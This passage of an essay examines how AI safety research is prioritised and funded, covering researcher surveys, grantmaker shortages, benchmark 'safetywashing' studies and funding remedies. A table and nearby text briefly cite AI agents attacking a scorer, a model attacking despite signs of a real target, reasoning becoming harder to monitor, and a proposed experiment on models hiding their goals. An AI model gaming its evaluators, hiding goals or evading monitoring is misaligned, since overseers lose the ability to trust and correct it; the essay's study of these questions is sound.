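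A 2025 survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is more useful for choosing projects. In it, 53 specialists rated 105 areas of reliability and security research by importance and by how much progress new money would bring. Tests for deception, monitoring of AI agents and research on how agents interact received high ratings. The rating for research on agent interactions looks justified after the attack on Hugging Face. But the survey covers much more than alignment, and 53 people spread over 105 areas can give only a rough ranking.

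Neither survey included a question about which of the four views is right. A respondent could call alignment very hard because it lacks a theory, because people can't check strong systems, or because companies won't cooperate, and each reason would support different grants.

### Which findings separate the views

The table shows how well each view anticipated the main findings. These are judgements, and supporters of a view could dispute them.

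| Finding | Iteration | Oversight-limit | Missing-theory | Institutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audit scores improve | Expected | Expected for now | Allowed | No clear prediction |
| Agents attack to learn about a scorer | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Written reasoning becomes harder to monitor | Mildly surprising | Expected | Allowed | Expected if readable designs cost more |
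| Flawed code makes a model broadly malicious | Surprising, though a repair followed | No clear prediction | Expected | No clear prediction |
| Misconfigured tests expose real targets | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Expected |
| Mythos 5 attacks despite signs of a real target | Allowed, as a fault to repair | Allowed | Allowed | Mildly surprising if set-up was the whole problem |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Mildly surprising |

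Improving scores and the attack on Hugging Face receive the most attention but do little to separate the three technical views. The decline in monitoring does more. To see how much more, compare two views, A and B:

new odds of A against B = old odds × (chance of the finding if A is right ÷ chance if B is right)

Suppose the iteration, oversight-limit and missing-theory views start at 60%, 30% and 10%, as in the earlier example about dividing a budget. If improving scores had a 90%, 80% and 60% chance under the three views, the probabilities barely change, to 64%, 29% and 7%. If the decline in monitoring had a 30%, 70% and 50% chance, they then become 45%, 47% and 8%. All these chances are invented, and someone who attributes the decline to one design decision would put the last three much closer together.

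The institutions view competes less directly with the other three, because a company can run a careless test and have a misaligned model at the same time. Its supporters have good evidence that ordinary mistakes let models do real damage, but much less evidence that fixing those mistakes would be enough.

The most informative experiment would be Hubinger's proposal to train models on long tasks that reward gaining influence and see whether they start to hide their goals. If the models stayed honest, the outcome he worries about most would look much less likely. If they learned to hide their goals, the good audit scores of 2025 and 2026 would provide little reassurance.

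## Whether funders can tell useful research from useless

An experiment like Hubinger's would need a funder who recognised that it was a good idea. Outside companies and governments, one of a few dozen grantmakers usually decides whether to fund such work, and they seldom get clear evidence of whether they chose well.

### How a grant is made

A Coefficient Giving grant begins when researchers send in a proposal, when an existing grantee asks for a renewal, or when a grantmaker notices that something is missing, decides what kind of organisation could supply it and looks for a founder. Grantmakers call it passive grantmaking when they respond to applications and active grantmaking when they start something nobody has proposed.

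The grantmaker then judges whether the project would help if it succeeded, and whether this team could carry it out. To do so, the grantmaker usually reads the plan, questions the applicants and talks to people who have worked with them. The grantmaker may also change the proposal, for example by suggesting a larger budget, before recommending it to a senior colleague. The process can be quick. Coefficient Giving approved its $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation.

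Funders can often judge researchers more easily than their research plans. A Fields Medal is excellent evidence that someone can do mathematics and attract other mathematicians, but it is no evidence about which mathematics would make AI safer.

Some funders turn these judgements into numbers. Assessors at the Long-Term Future Fund have scored each proposal from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average passed a threshold, at one point 2.9. Scores make proposals easier to compare, but applicants can't tell from a score what the assessors valued.

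The former head of an AI policy group, which closed after funders turned it down, complained in 2025 that the main AI safety funders didn't use written scoring criteria. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where charities earned points for results such as providing as many flats as they had promised. He wanted AI funders to score applications similarly and to explain in writing whenever they overruled the scores. He had an obvious grievance, and alignment researchers produce nothing as easy to count as flats. But written scores would at least let funders check, years later, which criteria had predicted good work.

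Estimates of cost-effectiveness are rare for a similar reason. The charity evaluator GiveWell can estimate the cost of saving a life with bed nets because researchers can compare deaths in places with and without them, but nobody can count the AI catastrophes a grant prevented. *GiveWell for AI safety* describes an attempt to evaluate AI safety nonprofits anyway. Its author couldn't assess more than 50 organisations at once, and found that dividing them into technical and governance work wasn't a natural way to narrow them down.

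A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund suggested measuring grants in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. He later decided that accurate estimates were too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best judgement. The two spending models discussed earlier differ by a factor of nearly 900 in their estimates of what $1 billion achieves, which supports his view. Two proposals on the same sub-problem are easier to compare, since most of this uncertainty affects both equally.

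### The shortage of grantmakers

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads a team of grantmakers at Coefficient, appealed for more applicants in a May 2026 post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually "just sit in an account for another year". Coefficient often hired fewer people than it planned, and it had closed a call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time finding founders.

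The writer Scott Alexander replied that he could immediately name five organisations that could use an extra $10 million well. He sometimes works as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has people investigate applicants for a month or two before they recommend grants. He argued that if their quick judgements are good, Coefficient could do the same, and if they are bad, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

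Muehlhauser answered that even a good organisation can be short of money for several reasons. It may want donors other than Coefficient, its needs may have grown since its last grant, or it may be waiting for somebody at Coefficient to have time. Extra money might do some good, but less than Coefficient could achieve by spending it elsewhere. In some cases he knew something discouraging about a grantee and wondered whether other funders did. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, most of them within the past year.

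More staff would shorten the queue and let Coefficient check more often whether a grantee needed money, but wouldn't help an organisation that fell below Coefficient's standard. Alexander's choice between good and bad judgement is too simple, because a month may be enough to assess a well-known organisation but not to create a new one. Muehlhauser expected his new staff to spend most of their time on strategy and creating new organisations.

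Marcus Abramovitch doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. He extrapolated from older estimates that about 1,400 people worked full time on AI safety, and took a figure of about 50 full-time grantmakers from a post by Julian Hazell, who used to work at Coefficient. That makes 28 workers per grantmaker, or roughly three organisations of ten people each. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants, and many grants are simple renewals, so the workload looked even lighter than the ratio suggests.

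A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the more relevant number was how many people could work on AI safety if somebody funded them. Renewals also take time, because grantmakers advise organisations on strategy and hiring. Abramovitch was not convinced. He argued that if there is plenty of money and too few good projects, some grantmakers should perhaps do the work themselves.

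Both sides seem to have a point. If each worker costs $250,000 a year (an invented figure), 28 workers cost $7 million, far less than the $30 million that a new grantmaker is supposed to give out. To spend the rest, the grantmaker would have to do things like pay for computing power, make multi-year grants or bring new people into the field. The case for hiring grantmakers therefore depends heavily on whether active grantmaking works. Aaron Scher, who helped write MIRI's draft treaty, made this point in July and said he had not seen evidence that would justify confidence that it works.

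### Why not lower the standards?

Several readers asked why Coefficient didn't hire slightly weaker candidates instead of leaving jobs empty. Muehlhauser answered that managers' time is also scarce, and a weak hire would take up some of it. He also said that grantmakers don't need years of experience, and that his team had hired several people straight from university. A rejected applicant later posted an email in which Coefficient said it had received over 1,500 applications. The jobs were therefore probably not empty for lack of willing people, though the figure doesn't show how many applicants would have been good at the work.

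Another reader asked why Coefficient didn't investigate grants less thoroughly. Hazell replied in June that AI safety funders were already investigating less thoroughly than a year earlier, and Coefficient has since confirmed that it shortened its investigations.

Whether that is wise depends on how much harm a bad grant does. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 30% of proposals are useful. In a given period, a grantmaker can either investigate ten proposals carefully, with a 90% chance of judging each correctly, or investigate forty quickly, with a 70% chance.

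| | Careful investigation | Quick investigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposals investigated | 10 | 40 |
| Useful projects funded | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| Bad projects funded | 0.7 | 8.4 |

Quick investigation is better here unless the average bad grant does at least 74% as much harm as a useful grant does good. That harm should include the good the money could have done later. A failed experiment that misleads nobody probably does much less harm than that, but a grant that speeds up AI, or teaches newcomers to imitate useless work as Wentworth fears, might not. Funders could therefore investigate most small experiments quickly and save careful investigation for projects that could do damage.

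### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Grantmakers would need less judgement if they could measure progress directly. Researchers often try to measure it with benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure safety or just how capable a model is.

They first collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, and combined them into one number:

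capability score = Σ (weight of test *j*) × (model's standardised result on test *j*)

They set the weights by principal component analysis, which finds the combination on which the models differ most. The resulting score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then ranked the models by this capability score and by their results on each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. The correlation ranges from −100% for exactly opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones.

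| What the benchmark is used to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress in supervising stronger systems | QuALITY | 89% |
| Knowledge of ethical norms | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
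| Not repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely related to capability, so a developer could improve its results on them just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety. They blame it partly on companies' public relations and partly on researchers who describe capability work as safety work to win grants.

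A benchmark with a high correlation can still show that a new method helped, if researchers test the same model before and after applying the method. Ren and colleagues accept this but warn that researchers tend to stop following such testing rules once a benchmark becomes popular. A high correlation also gives funders a reason to spend elsewhere. If a property improves as models become more capable, companies will probably improve it without a grant, although people with the oversight-limit view would not expect this to last.

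Ren and colleagues also concluded that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that people can't reliably predict by argument alone which benchmarks will track capability. Many theoretical questions have no benchmark, so their method can't show whether those questions matter.

Later studies support the warning but complicate it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, eight of which they left out of the main analysis because of technical problems. For ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour, a model's rank on one test was more closely related to its capability than to its rank on other tests of the same property. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and of whether they refuse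 harmless ones, did measure something separate from capability. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

They also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. Two benchmarks were more likely to agree if they used the same scoring method than if they were supposed to measure the same property. An applicant who can choose the test can therefore choose one on which their model scores well. The tests may disagree because a word like "bias" can cover several different things, not because they are bad tests.

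Tests of AI agents have similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an exploratory study, examined four of them. In one, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of them are. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1 on the main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records at least to some extent. Wang and colleagues also saw an apparent trade-off between scores on two of the tests in their first seven models, but it disappeared when they compared 18.

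More encouraging evidence comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which tested 24 models in 904 scenarios where good behaviour, such as admitting an error, had a downside. Models that did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on others, so there may be some general quality to measure. That quality isn't simply size, since Mistral's large model scored slightly lower than its small one. But the judge was a Claude model, and two Claude models came top. Petrova and Burden found negligible favouritism, and people mostly agreed with the judge's scores, though they often gave different reasons for them.

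The problem may go beyond individual benchmarks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and argues that the field has overlooked what safety engineers have learned over decades about modeling and measuring risk.

Funders can still use benchmarks sensibly by requiring applicants to test the same model before and after applying their method. Applicants should use several tests with different scoring methods, including tests they haven't seen. Chen and colleagues used several of these precautions when Claude searched for ways to reduce ten known failures. For theory, or for failures that no model shows yet, funders have to rely on people's judgement.

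### Errors that funders and researchers share

Bad judgement does less damage when funders make different mistakes. Suppose each funder wrongly rejects a good project 40% of the time. If the project applies to three funders who judge independently, all of them will reject it about 6% of the time. If all three follow the same adviser, that rises to 40%.

AI safety funding is closer to the second case than the number of funders suggests. Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient also advises dozens of other funders, some of which could give away billions. A blind spot at Coefficient can therefore affect how other funders' money is spent.

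One argument for having one main funder is that it learns more. Coefficient has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and sees confidential information that a new donor would not. It can also make grants as large as the one to Resolution.

A single funder is also safer when a project could do harm, because when there are several funders, only one has to approve it. If each funder wrongly approves a harmful project 10% of the time, the project has a 27% chance of getting money from at least one of three independent funders. Having many funders is therefore best for research that would do no harm if it failed. For work that might speed up AI, it makes sense for funders to consult one another before approving it.

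Money from AI companies and their staff creates a different bias. Donors whose wealth is in AI stock would lose money if research led governments to halt development, and they may prefer to believe that safety is an engineering problem their colleagues are solving. This can affect their grants even if they are honest. People who work at a company also tend to share its assumptions, and may still hold them after selling their stock.

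But these donors often know more about current models than anyone else, and their companies control the computing power and internal access that some research needs. Many of them took their jobs because they worried about AI. If charities refused their money, much of it would go to other causes, and work the companies disliked would be no easier to fund.

Researchers often need to please both Coefficient and the companies. Someone on a grant this year may want a job at Anthropic next year, so criticising either is risky. Researchers also read the same calls for proposals and learn which subjects are popular. A grantmaker who then receives forty applications about monitoring AI agents may conclude that the field thinks monitoring is important, even though the applicants were mostly responding to what funders asked for.

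Some of this influence is useful. A grantmaker who knows the field can steer an applicant away from something others have already tried, and researchers who need access to a company's models have to learn which problems arise in practice. The money also doesn't prevent all criticism. Several of Desai's co-authors work at Microsoft, and others have had support from Coefficient, OpenAI or Google. They still reported that BBQ-accuracy, often the only bias benchmark in companies' announcements of new models, may measure reasoning rather than bias. But one paper is weak evidence, because nobody can count the criticisms that researchers decided not to publish. Criticising a benchmark is also easier than arguing that a funder's whole strategy is wrong.

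### Proposed remedies

One way to make mistakes less similar is to use regrantors, who independently choose grants from a budget provided by a donor. In notes for a talk, Manifund (2025), a nonprofit funding platform, compared today's grants to a command economy and complained of slow decisions and "funder chicken", in which each funder holds back, hoping another will pay. A regrantor can act without waiting. In the discussion of Muehlhauser's post, Peter Slattery proposed letting many people make very small grants and giving larger budgets to those who choose well.

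Regrantors add variety only if they think differently from the main funder. If Coefficient's former staff choose regrantors from their friends, those regrantors will probably repeat Coefficient's mistakes more quickly. A donor could instead pick people who have publicly disagreed with Coefficient, and ask them to consult others before funding anything that might speed up AI. Donors will still find it hard to tell which regrantors choose well, since good research may take years to produce results.

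Forecasts could provide an earlier signal. A useful forecast compares two chances:

effect of a grant = chance of a result with the grant − chance without it

In the summer of 2026, a company that sells an AI forecasting tool used it to estimate, for each of 18 open proposals, the chance that outsiders would use the work in a specified way by the end of 2028. The tool estimated that $589,000 would raise the chance from 46% to 49% for Timaeus, the research group that some of Resolution's founders came from. It estimated that $144,000 would raise the chance from 22% to 33% for Abram Demski's work on how an AI system could trust its successor.

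These figures don't show that Demski's work is the better investment. Timaeus may gain little on this measure because other researchers are already likely to use its methods. Use by other researchers is also a poor guide if the whole field is making the same mistake. People can check only the forecast for the amount of money a project actually received, because they never see what it would have done with a different amount. Forecasts are more useful for showing which grantmakers have good judgement. If one repeatedly predicts which experiments will work and another doesn't, the first should probably have the larger budget.

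Another idea is to pay after success. Investors cover the cost of a project, and a funder later rewards them if it turned out to be valuable. This would address Manifund's complaint that grants depend on what the work costs and not on what it is worth. The reward has to be large, because investors must at least break even:

smallest reward = cost ÷ chance of success

If funders pay only after a project succeeds, a $1 million project with a 5% chance of success needs a reward of at least $20 million to break even on average. Funders don't have to predict which projects will succeed, but they still have to recognise success, and MIRI thinks hardly anyone could recognise a solution to alignment. Payment after success is therefore best for problems with good tests, such as finding hidden goals that other researchers have planted in a model. It also encourages investors to gamble, since they profit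 if a project goes well but don't pay for the damage if the project speeds up AI.

Milestones carry less risk for researchers, because they get some money at the start. Suppose that a fifth of projects are good and that each costs $10 million. Funding every project in full then costs $50 million for each good one. If the funder pays $2 million first and continues only if the project passes a test, the results depend on the test:

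| Test after the first $2 million | Cost per good project completed |
| --- | --- |
| No test, every project continues | $50 million |
| Good projects pass 80% of the time, bad ones 20% | $28.5 million |
| Half of each pass, as in a coin toss | $60 million |

A milestone that doesn't separate good projects from bad ones is worse than none. For a theoretical project, a deadline for publishing a paper is probably such a milestone. Funders would do better to ask whether the researchers have tested their main assumption and reported the result, and to keep paying some of them even if the result is disappointing, so that they have no reason to hide it.

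Funders could also publish reviews of grants that failed. In the discussion of Muehlhauser's post, one reader argued that Coefficient should publicly examine what went wrong with its 2017 grant to OpenAI instead of just recruiting more people. Coefficient says it has learned a great deal from watching its grants over the past decade, but other donors can't use lessons it keeps private. But a harsh review could end somebody's career, and grantees may be less candid with a funder that might publish what they say.

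Reviewers could reduce the harm by waiting a few years, letting grantees reply, and choosing grants at random so that being reviewed wouldn't suggest a grant had failed. Since Coefficient's staff would be judging their own decisions, outsiders should do at least some of the work. Reviewers should also look at a sample of rejected proposals, because a funder that studies only its grants can't find the good projects it turned down. Some rejected applicants will have found money elsewhere, and their results would give a rough idea of what Coefficient missed, though these applicants were probably stronger than the average one it rejected.
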